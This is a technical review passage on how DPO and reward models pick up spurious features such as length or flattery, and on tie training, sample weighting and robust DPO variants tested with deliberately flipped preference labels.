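*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how DPO learns spurious features, as opposed to the causal features that determine an answer's true value. Its main theorem is that DPO will in general give weight to spurious features if they differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, or if they correlate with causal features. This can happen even when every label is correct, and more data from the same source does not help. The same analysis covers the reward models used in RLHF.

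The theorem assumes a log-linear policy, so training can change only the weights θ on a fixed set of features. It also assumes that changing an answer's spurious features, but not its causal ones, would leave people's preferences the same. No feature may be an exact combination of the others. Margins must also stay well below 1 in size, which is most plausible early in training.

Let Δφ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, μ the average of Δφ over the data, and Σ the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. If θ̃ is the change in the weights since the reference policy, a pair's margin is z = βθ̃·Δφ. For small margins, DPO's gradient weight σ(−z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, and the average gradient becomes

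−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ̃

Training settles where this is zero, at Σθ̃ = (2/β)μ. With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the spurious weight is

θ̃_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

This is zero only if Σ_cc μ_s equals Σ_cs μ_c. Moya and colleagues treat that as a coincidence and say their theorem holds "generically".

The same solution minimises the average of (2 − z)², so for small margins DPO resembles a least-squares fit in which every pair has a target margin of 2, however close the two answers are in quality. If the margin depended on quality alone, close pairs would fall short of the target, and a feature such as length can make up part of the shortfall.

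For example, suppose the better answer wins every comparison, with a quality gap of 1 in half the pairs and 3 in the other half. At both gap sizes, the winner is one unit longer than the loser in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. The formula then gives quality a weight of 0.36 and length a weight of 0.17, in units of 2/β, so the policy favors longer answers even though every label is correct.

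A scorer that detects wrong labels would leave the result unchanged because it would find none here, and one that downweights high-loss pairs would make the result worse. The pairs with the highest loss are those where the quality gap is small and the shorter answer won. They make up a tenth of the data and are the best evidence that length doesn't matter. Removing them raises the weight on length to 0.35 and lowers the weight on quality to 0.29.

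Weights can fix the problem if the developer knows which feature to target. Giving a weight of 0.25 to the 80% of pairs won by the longer answer balances the data, and the learned weight on length falls to zero. The downweighted pairs contain no errors. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses weights in a similar way to update a model's factual knowledge without teaching it a style. It adds pairs that differ only in style, labels the style that usually wins as the loser, and gives each added pair a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of ordinary pairs. The average style difference between winners and losers is then zero at the start of training.

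### How general the theorem is

The theorem excludes a coincidence that occurs in a standard case. Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, using only the causal features, so that the spurious features add no information about which answer won. DPO is then a correctly specified logistic regression. With unlimited data, its loss is minimized by the true feature weights divided by β, which are zero for every spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with quality. The claim that DPO learns every feature that correlates with true value is therefore too strong. In the length example, DPO gives weight to length because the better answer wins close comparisons as reliably as easy ones, which the Bradley-Terry model does not allow. DPO would also give weight to length if the raters themselves liked longer answers.

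But a policy may never reach that minimum. The first training step moves the weights in proportion to μ, so any feature that is more common in winners gains weight, even if longer training would remove it. Moya and colleagues ran one simulation in which the rater used only causal features. The spurious weight overshot its predicted value, then drifted down but was still too high after 15,000 steps. DPO training is usually short, so this early effect may matter more in practice than the final optimum.

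A weight on a spurious feature does little harm while the correlation holds. If the correlation reverses, the part of the margin that came from spurious features changes sign. To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees correlated almost perfectly with the better choice in training. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when that correlation stayed, disappeared or reversed.

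| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with a large spurious contrast | 92 | 83 | 87 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with a small spurious contrast | 91 | 82 | 77 |

With ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by 28 points under reversal. It stayed above 50%, so the model had also learnt something about what makes a hotel better.

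The experiment controls the correlation, which is rarely possible with real preference data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines a more natural case, in which a single pair of models writes all the answers, so any habit that distinguishes the two models correlates with winning. During DPO on such data, the policy's margins and its accuracy on the pairs rose without a matching improvement in the policy. This did not happen when the answers came from a larger pool of models. The paper infers that the policy learned systematic differences between the two models besides the intended preference, though the evidence is indirect.

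### Training on ties

The last two rows of the table show tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose. A tie is a pair of answers with equal true value and different spurious features. The developer adds ties to the ordinary data and, for each one, either picks the winner at random or includes the pair in both orders. The loss function stays the same.

Random labels on ties still change the policy because DPO gives more weight to pairs where the policy's ordering disagrees with the label. If the policy favours the flattering answer in a tie by a margin of 2, a label that agrees gets a gradient weight of 0.12 and one that disagrees gets 0.88. With random labels, this produces an average push of 0.38 against flattery, which shrinks with the margin and reaches zero when the margin does. The two answers have equal causal features, so the tie does not directly change the weights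 on those features.

In the length example, if ties that differ by one unit of length make up 30% of the data, the weight on length falls from 0.17 to 0.11, and at 50% it falls to 0.07. The weight on quality rises slightly, to 0.37 and 0.38. Larger contrasts work faster. For a simple case, Moya and colleagues derive an upper bound on the share of the spurious weight that remains:

αλ₀ / [αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²]

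Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ₀ is the variance of the spurious differences in them, and σ² is their variance in the ties. If α is 0.7 and σ² is five times λ₀, at most 32% remains. The proof also requires, roughly, that the ties do not change the causal weights in a way that increases the pull towards spurious ones.

The hotel experiment used near-ties, so the ties don't have to be exact. The models trained with ties also saw more data, which could explain some of the gain. But the two sets of ties were the same size, and the models trained on the set with the larger contrast did 10 points better under reversal. In a separate test with a small neural network, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy under reversal from about 25% to 70%.

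*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) examines which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent on it, and a margin of 1 produces about nine times the push of a margin of 0.1. Some ties can increase reliance on spurious features, because the causal weights readjust while the tie acts on the other weights. Choosing the ties with the largest margins reduced this reliance about as much as choosing ties at random, but with fewer ties.

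Weighting schemes may discard near-tied pairs that could help correct a bias toward flattery. The Anthropic team dropped its weakest preferences, some of which were probably near-ties. These pairs would first need new random labels, because a rater who settles close calls by choosing the more flattering response produces labels that reinforce the bias.

Tie training also requires someone to judge that two answers are equal. If that judge relies on how good an answer looks after careful inspection, it can't take the policy beyond that standard. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* accepts this limit and notes that the ties would still reduce the weight on how good an answer looks at a glance.

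### Weights in networks that fit all their data

A weight can also lose its effect over the course of training, even when the scorer has correctly identified a bad sample. Take a logistic regression on two pairs, one trusted and one suspect, that share no features. Give the suspect pair a weight of 0.1. The total loss is −log σ(a) − 0.1 log σ(b), where a is the margin of the trusted pair and b that of the suspect one. Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from zero, gives

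a + e^a = 1 + t and b + e^b = 1 + 0.1t

where t is the training time.

| Training time | Margin, trusted pair | Margin, suspect pair | Suspect margin as a share of trusted | Probability given to the suspect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.18 | 0.48 | 0.898 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 6.90 | 0.75 | 0.999 |

Early in training, the weight of 0.1 reduces the suspect pair's influence roughly tenfold. Later, both margins keep growing and the gap between them approaches log 10, or 2.30. The weight therefore delays learning of the bad label but doesn't prevent it. A weight of zero would keep the suspect margin at zero throughout training.

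Data are separable when some setting of the model's parameters orders every pair as labelled. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that a linear classifier trained on such data approaches the max-margin solution with or without weights. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of θ. In the length example, it ignores length as long as every pair keeps a positive weight. If a filter removes the tenth of pairs with the highest loss, the max-margin solution for the remaining pairs values length as much as quality. Unlike soft weights, filtering can therefore change the solution that training approaches, for better or worse.

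In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained neural networks with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the tests on toy data and small images and reached broadly the same conclusion.

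*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, including those of distributionally robust optimization. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than samples and a squared loss. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Weights change the combination, but every update stays within the space those inputs span. Only one point in that space fits all the data, so any training that brings the error to zero must end there. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, unweighted training and two kinds of weighting all converged to the same parameters.

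For very wide neural networks, Zhai and colleagues prove that weighted and unweighted training end with nearly the same predictions. The proofs require each weight to settle at a value above zero, so they do not cover filtering, which sets some weights to zero. With regularisation, weighting can make a substantial difference only if the regularisation is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

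### How far this applies to DPO

The separable example uses the DPO loss, so its long-run behaviour carries over to any dataset that a policy can fit completely. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs may be able to fit much of a preference dataset. In the earlier example, however, the same comparison has 60 honest and 40 flattering wins, so no policy can fit all 100 labels. The loss then has a finite minimum, and a weight of 0.25 changes that minimum permanently. Real datasets lie between these cases, depending on how much a model generalises between similar prompts.

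Training time matters more than the reference policy. On a separable dataset, the DPO loss keeps falling as margins grow, for any β. A smaller β only means the policy must move further to reach the same margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.18 requires a change of about 22 in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. A policy stays near its reference largely because training stops early, which also preserves the effect of the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) similarly reports that, over a finite number of steps, weights can still affect generalisation through the margins and the balance between training and target distributions.

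The washout argument is therefore weak for DPO with one or two passes over the data, and stronger for a reward model trained for many passes, which has no reference policy. A developer can check which case applies by measuring how often the trained model ranks the downweighted pairs as labelled. If it reproduces nearly all of those labels with large margins, the weights have probably lost much of their effect.

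Some theory also supports weighting. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that well-designed weights can tighten the bound on a model's error in selected regions of the data, where the model can be confident. This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues, who study where training converges, because the 2025 result concerns how accurately a model can estimate from limited data.

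### When a value-weighted loss does worse

Training with weights can produce a worse weighted loss than training without them, even if every label is right and training stops at the best moment. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, so a developer might give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of others. Autor and colleagues compared this with training on the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards, and judged both by the weighted loss. The model trained without weights did better in all five runs and at every stage of training. An image-classification task with a different kind of network gave the same ranking.

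The adjustment multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 99, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes 84% and one of 50% becomes 99%. A model trained with the weights should produce these inflated numbers directly. According to Autor and colleagues, the inflation also makes the model learn less. Once most predictions are high, distinguishing a 5% risk from a 50% risk reduces the loss by less, and the gradients for learning that distinction are weaker. A model that learned perfectly would still make the distinction, but real models learn imperfectly and may not.

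Those weights express the cost of an error, but weights in preference learning usually express doubt about a label, so the result does not transfer directly. It does suggest testing a different approach, in which a reward model is trained on all the comparisons equally and a penalty is then subtracted from flattering answers. Such a penalty matched the soft weight exactly in the 60/40 example, but that calculation assumes perfect learning. A practical drawback is that the developer must detect flattery in every new answer the reward model scores, whereas a sample weight requires detection only in the training data.

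### The statistical cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more on some samples than on others, which increases its random error. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 samples have a weight of 0.1 and the other 100 have a weight of 1. The weights sum to 190 and their squares to 109, so the effective sample size is 190²/109, or about 331. If the samples are independent and equally noisy, the weighted average is about as precise as an equally weighted average of 331 samples. Its random error is about 1.7 times as large as it would be if all 1,000 samples had equal weight.

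The loss in effective sample size depends on how many samples the scorer downweights. If it gives a weight of 0.1 to only 100 of the 1,000 samples, the effective size is still 919. In the earlier example, the weights that removed the reliance on length gave 80% of the data a weight of 0.25, which reduces the effective size to 640 per 1,000 samples. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the effective size.

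Whether downweighting is worth its drawbacks depends on how biased the distrusted samples are. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer honest answers to flattering ones, and the true rate is near one half. The raters are reliable in 100 comparisons, but in the other 900 the honest answer wins less often than it should. The table shows the typical error of the estimate in percentage points, combining bias and random error.

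| Bias in the 900 comparisons | Equal weights | Weight of 0.1 | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 points | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 20 points | 18.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

When the bias is 1 point, the developer does best to leave the data alone, even though the scorer has correctly identified the worse comparisons. A soft weight is best at 5 points, and removal is best at 20. A developer who knows which samples are suspect but not how large their bias is cannot tell which option is best.

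## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can test robust training methods by adding label errors deliberately. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of the pairs in a preference dataset, train a policy on the result, and compare it with a policy trained on the original labels. Because they know which pairs they swapped, they can also check whether the method gave those pairs low weights.

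Some studies compare each method with DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the method has made up for the damage from the corrupted labels. Others compare it with DPO trained on the same corrupted labels. The win rate in this comparison can rise with the flip rate even if the method gets no better, because plain DPO gets worse.

The original labels contain errors too. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) checked 8,000 unaltered pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used in several of these experiments, and found that a reward model's ranking differed from the label in 22.9% of them. Not every difference is a labeling error, but an experiment with "no flips" still contains some wrong labels.

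### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w, the probability that its label reports the true preference and not the opposite. For a pair with margin z, the probability of the recorded label is then

wσ(z) + (1 − w)σ(−z)

This is the mixture that Robust DPO and cDPO start from, with a separate flip rate of 1 − w for each pair, where w is the pair's reliability. At w = 1 the pair trains the policy as in DPO, at w = 0.5 it has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts as swapped. A reliability slightly above 0.5 therefore almost removes a pair, which would not happen if the reliability simply multiplied the loss. At a margin of −2, a reliability of 0.54 cuts the gradient weight from 0.88 to about 0.02.

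If every reliability w were free to vary, training could discount any label that conflicted with the policy. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on −log w. It rises steeply enough near w = 1 that mild disagreement leaves w at exactly 1. It then levels off, so the penalty stays limited even for a complete reversal.

The method first divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins, which gives a standardised margin s. If s is above −c, where c is a cut-off that the developer chooses, the reliability stays at 1. Otherwise the first update sets it to

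w = λ(1 − m) / [2|m|(1 + λ)], where m = tanh(s/2) and λ = e^c − 1

Further updates lower it a little more. With the settings that Luo and colleagues used for language models (c = 0.85), a pair with s = −2 ends at about 0.64, and no pair falls below 0.54. The method can reverse labels at other settings, but here it only downweights them. Training uses plain DPO for the first 7% of updates, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy.

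The strongest competing method in their tests was PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, which treats each label as possibly correct, swapped or a tie. It standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high value shifts weight towards the ordinary DPO loss, a low value towards the loss with the answers exchanged, and a value near zero towards a loss that discourages a strong preference for either answer. Because the method subtracts the average, it can treat a label as probably swapped even when the policy agrees with it, but less strongly than usual.

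Luo and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They swapped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels and repeated each run with three random seeds. They gave Robust DPO and cDPO the true flip rate, which a developer would not normally know. On 2,000 prompts, a Skywork reward model compared each policy's answers with those of DPO trained on the original labels. The table shows win rates after two passes over the data.

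| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Plain DPO's win rate falls steadily as the flip rate rises. The drop is smaller with Robust DPO and larger with cDPO. The two methods that evaluate each pair separately maintain their win rates at every flip rate. Reliability-Weighted DPO's apparent rise to 55.1 is small compared with the standard deviation across seeds, which was 2.9 points at that flip rate.

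This stability appears only in the second pass. After one pass, the win rate of Reliability-Weighted DPO against the same two-pass DPO model falls from 48.8 with no labels flipped to 31.6 with 30% flipped. Plain DPO's win rate falls less, from 37.8 to 26.4. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights depend on the policy's margins, which become more informative with further training.

The results without flipped labels also suggest that the method speeds up training. It leads DPO by 11 points after one pass, but by less than 3 points after two.

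### Where the corrections land

Luo and colleagues measure how well the corrections target swapped pairs. They define the correction to a pair as 1 − w and calculate the share of the total correction that falls on swapped pairs. If the corrections were spread at random, this share would equal the flip rate. For PLC-DPO, they use the weight that its loss puts on the exchanged label instead of 1 − w.

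| Flip rate | Share of correction on swapped pairs, PLC-DPO | Share of correction on swapped pairs, Reliability-Weighted DPO | Swapped pairs it flags | Unswapped pairs it flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

The last three columns describe Reliability-Weighted DPO, which flags a pair by assigning it a reliability below 1. Flagged pairs are much more likely to have been swapped than pairs chosen at random, but the method misses about 70% of the swapped pairs. At flip rates of 10% and 20%, most flagged pairs were not swapped, though some of their labels may be errors in the original data.

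No method could catch all the swaps. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew one answer's true score lead d over the other, and considered a swap as likely as not, would misjudge whether the label was swapped with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|). For a lead of one point, that is 27%. Finding every swapped label in a dataset of n pairs requires leads of roughly log n, or about 10 points for the dataset used here. With a lead that large, the better answer almost never loses. In a simulation where only comparisons with a lead of at least 3.5 points had swapped labels, the method flagged 95% of the swaps and 0.8% of the correct labels.

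The language model's detection rates are too low to easily explain its win rates. At a flip rate of 30%, removing every flagged pair would still leave about 26% of the remaining labels swapped. Judging by how plain DPO's results change with the flip rate, that drop should raise the win rate by about 3 points, but Reliability-Weighted DPO is nearly 21 points ahead of DPO. This estimate is rough because the method may catch the most damaging swaps, those with the largest gradient weights in DPO.

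PLC-DPO reaches the same win rates with corrections that land no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because Luo and colleagues recorded the weights of their own method during the second pass but recalculated those of PLC-DPO from the final policy, which had already trained on every swapped label twice. Cho and colleagues tracked their scores over the course of training and found better aim. At a flip rate of 20%, a randomly chosen swapped pair had a higher flip score than a randomly chosen unswapped pair 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. (This measure is called AUROC.)

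The policies with higher win rates are less accurate as rankers. After training with 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO correctly ranks 65.3% of held-out pairs with their original labels and cDPO 66.9%, compared with 61.2% for Reliability-Weighted DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. The latter two are more accurate at lower flip rates. Luo and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy does not track the quality of the generated answers in this experiment.

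The choice of judge may also matter. Cho and colleagues found that on unaltered pairs, a high flip score predicts that a reward model will disagree with the dataset's label, with an AUROC of 0.78. That reward model and the judge used in both papers come from the same Skywork research. By reversing those labels, PLC-DPO may move the policy towards the judge's preferences and away from the dataset's. This would raise the policy's win rate and lower its ranking accuracy even if PLC-DPO found none of the planted errors. The change would still be an improvement if the judge is right about those pairs.

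In a test on uncorrupted data with a larger Qwen model, PLC-DPO's gains over DPO were smaller when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge than when Skywork was. The PLC-DPO policy beat DPO on 77% of the 80 prompts in the Vicuna benchmark according to Skywork, and on 61% according to Claude. On AlpacaEval 2, it won on 61% of prompts according to Skywork, and on 57% of a 200-prompt subset according to Claude.

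Cho and colleagues also tested whether downweighting is enough without reversing any labels. With uncorrupted training data, a version of their method that only downweighted uncertain pairs had an average win rate of 53.4% against DPO across four benchmarks. The full method reached 59.0%, and removing only label reversal lowered that to 51.6%. These results favour reversal, but the win rates are based on the Skywork judge's decisions.

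### Learning the weighting rule

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to learn the weighting rule, whereas Luo and colleagues wrote their rule for turning margins into reliabilities themselves. For each pair, the network receives the margin and the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards (each is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's). It outputs a weight between zero and one that multiplies the pair's DPO loss.

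Training has two levels. The inner level updates the policy on the weighted loss. The outer level takes a trial update, evaluates the updated policy on a second objective, and adjusts the network so that the weights it assigns to samples lead to better results on that objective.

Qu and colleagues prove what this can achieve in ideal conditions, where the second objective uses correct labels. Weighted training recovers p, the true probability that the better answer wins, from the recorded probability q if labels favouring the better answer have more weight than labels favouring the worse one, by a factor of

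[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

For p = 0.90, the factor is 3.2 at a flip rate of 20% and 6.5 at 40%, so the weights should distinguish more sharply between labels when the data is noisier.

A developer may have no correct labels. Qu and colleagues therefore use an objective for the outer level that needs no preference labels. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and check whether the policy orders the same two answers the same way for both versions. A pair counts towards this objective only if the policy gives one order a probability of at least 60%.

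The experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, trained to summarise Reddit posts and to answer prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with 20, 30 or 40% of the preference labels swapped. GPT-5.1 compared 800 answers from each policy with those of standard DPO. The table shows win rates calculated from the paper's scores, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
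|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39 | 38 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Robust DPO | 66 | 71 | 71 | 63 | 66 | 61 |
| Dr. DPO | 72 | 76 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 62 |
| Learned weights | 74 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 80 | 62 |

The learned weights come first or tie for first in all six settings, but they beat Dr. DPO by more than 3 points in only two. Their lead also depends on the confidence threshold. For summaries with 20% of the labels flipped, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% lowers their win rate from 74% to 67%, below Dr. DPO's.

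The weights separated swapped from unswapped pairs less well as the noise increased, the opposite of what the theory requires. For summaries, unswapped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and swapped pairs 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. For dialogue at 40%, they were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely separated the two groups, but the policy won 62% of its comparisons with DPO.

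Qu and colleagues compared the learned rule with a fixed weight of σ(z), which is the relative weight Dr. DPO applies at its default setting. The fixed rule did as well as the learned one on summaries with 30% of labels flipped and on dialogue with 20% flipped. The largest gains from learning the rule were about 6 points, on summaries with 40% flipped and on dialogue with 30% flipped.

They also gave the outer level a set of correct labels instead of the translated prompts. This helped by less than 2 points for summaries with 40% of the labels flipped, and made little difference or did worse elsewhere. They suggest that a small set of correct labels may not represent the full range of preferences.

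### High losses and near-ties

wDPO, which partly exchanges suspect labels and limits the extreme losses of near-ties, now has a revised version called CompassDPO. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, describe the same two corrections as controls on the direction and size of each training update.

The partial exchange applies to the pairs with the most negative margins, and the exchanged loss's share averages at most 0.3 across the batch. Liu and colleagues limit losses above the batch's 70th percentile but keep those pairs in the data because many are difficult examples with correct labels.

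Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained on safety comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 60 | 58 | 17 | 13 |
| 10% | 61 | 66 | 59 | 20 | 17 |
| 20% | 66 | 67 | 61 | 25 | 19 |
| 30% | 69 | 71 | 66 | 32 | 22 |

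CompassDPO does best at every flip rate, but its lead over DPO is already 44 points when no labels are deliberately flipped and grows to only 47 when 30% are. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than repairing those flips, perhaps from correcting errors in the original labels or from another effect on training. Applied alone, the limit on high losses helped more than the partial exchange of labels.

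An earlier experiment had a similar pattern. In 2024, Wu and colleagues measured ranking accuracy as the flip rate rose from zero to 40%. DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% and Dr. DPO's from 66.2% to 58.8%, so Dr. DPO's lead grew only from 2.6 to 3.6 points. They interpreted its lead with no flips as a sign that the dataset already contained wrong labels.

Cho and colleagues added near-ties to UltraFeedback by replacing up to 30% of its pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, and labelling one answer in each as the winner at random. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, the average win rate of PLC-DPO against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. *RE-PO*'s method, which has no category for ties, reached 51.6%.

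The scores for individual pairs explain little of this gain. When Cho and colleagues applied a policy trained on unaltered data to the set with 30% ties, the average tie score was 0.094 for the planted ties and 0.084 for other pairs. The policy did assign lower confidence to the labels of the planted ties, but mostly because it gave them higher flip scores. In a separate run with 5% ties, the method reduced the net push towards the recorded winner by a factor of 4.5 on the planted pairs.

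### How the standard corrections compare

Three of these studies tested cDPO and Robust DPO with 30% of labels swapped. The table gives the difference from plain DPO in percentage points of win rate. The sizes of these differences are not comparable between rows, because Qu and colleagues compared each policy directly with DPO, while the other rows show one win rate minus another.

| Experiment at 30% flips | cDPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
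|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts, Luo and colleagues | −4.6 | +5.5 | – |
| Summaries, Qu and colleagues | −12 | +21 | +26 |
| Dialogue, Qu and colleagues | −10 | +16 | +22 |
| Safety, Liu and colleagues | +0.9 | +1.1 | +11.1 |

Robust DPO helps in all four experiments, and Dr. DPO does better wherever researchers tested both. cDPO's poor results fit the theory, since softening the labels weakens preferences that the swaps have already weakened. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) had found the same problem on a planning task, where a version of cDPO using soft labels scored 9 to 10 points below DPO at flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%.

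ROPO reduces the weight of suspect pairs and discards some of them, but never reverses a label. Cho and colleagues tested it on two other datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared it with DPO trained on the same labels, with and without corruption.

| Method | Nectar, no flips | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix, no flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
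| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

With flipped labels, ROPO stays within 3 points of PLC-DPO, so downweighting and filtering can do nearly as well as reversal. But on the original Nectar labels, ROPO loses about three in four comparisons to plain DPO. Liang and colleagues had conceded that DPO's weighting might be better on clean data, and this result suggests that a developer who overestimates the noise can end up with a much worse model than plain DPO would produce.

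Cho and colleagues also compared ROPO with DPO trained on the original labels, using a smaller model and the 80 Vicuna prompts. ROPO won 55.6, 55.0, 65.0 and 56.9% of comparisons at flip rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%. The jump at 20% is probably noise, since the sampling error with so few prompts is 5 to 6 points. ROPO beat the DPO baseline at every flip rate, while Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 51.3 to 33.8%.

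### Errors that depend on content

Uniform random label flips are unusually easy to handle. When fewer than half the labels are flipped, the overall preferences become weaker but don't reverse, so the policy can learn the right pattern from the correct majority and then be used to detect the flipped labels.

Luo and colleagues demonstrate this in simulations where each pair has numerical features and the true weight of each feature is known. When labels are flipped at random, DPO learns preferences that are too weak, but the direction of its weights, which determines how it ranks answers, is about as accurate as that of any robust method. The robust methods mainly improve the strength of the preferences.

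They then made label flips more likely for pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. This resembles raters who share an irrelevant taste. When the features had skewed distributions, the errors changed the direction of the learned weights. The table shows the average angle between the learned and the true direction.

| Flip rate | DPO on correct labels | DPO on corrupted labels | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
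|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 9° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 9° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 9° | 58° | 59° |

Reliability-Weighted DPO removed about a quarter of the added error at a flip rate of 10% and none at 40%. No other method recovered the direction at 40% either. Luo and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a validation set with correct labels, an advantage that a developer with biased raters would lack.

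The theory behind the method has the same limitation. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the method can recover the true preferences and identify the clearest flips even when a fixed share of labels is wrong, but only if the initial DPO fit already points in the right direction. They note that even a minority of flipped labels can violate this condition if they are concentrated on certain features. The proof also does not cover the settings used for the language model.

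Language models show a similar weakness when the errors are not uniform. In a second set of tests, Cho and colleagues swapped the labels of hard pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, the AUROC of their flip score was 0.49, compared with 0.73 in their test with random flips. At 5% it was 0.29, well below chance. The average flip score in that run was 0.07 for the swapped pairs and 0.28 for the rest, so the method rated the planted errors as less likely to be flipped than the other labels. They caution that the unswapped pairs include natural errors and ambiguous cases, which may deserve high flip scores.

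Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 100 of which compare an honest answer with a flattering one. The honest answer is always better. If 10% of all labels are swapped at random, the honest answer still wins about 90 of those 100 comparisons. A scorer that gives a weight of 0.25 to labels that go against the majority raises the fitted preference for honesty from 0.90 to 0.97.

With the same total of 100 wrong labels, 70 could instead fall among the 100 comparisons between honesty and flattery. The honest answer would then win only 30 of those comparisons, and the policy would learn to prefer flattery. The 30 correct labels would have the highest losses, and giving them a weight of 0.25 would lower the preference for honesty from 0.30 to 0.10. The overall flip rate would still be 10%, so a test that reports results only by flip rate would not distinguish the two cases.

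Success with randomly flipped labels is therefore no evidence that a method can correct a shared preference for a shortcut. Qu and colleagues' consistency check might also miss such a preference, since a policy that prefers flattering answers will probably still prefer them after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

Correcting such errors requires information about what causes them. Luo and colleagues describe a method, FA-DPO, that uses features of a pair, such as those a developer suspects of misleading the raters, to predict the probability that the pair's label was flipped. Its guarantee holds only if this model of the errors is correct, so the developer must already know which features to include.

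## A classifier that scores every sample

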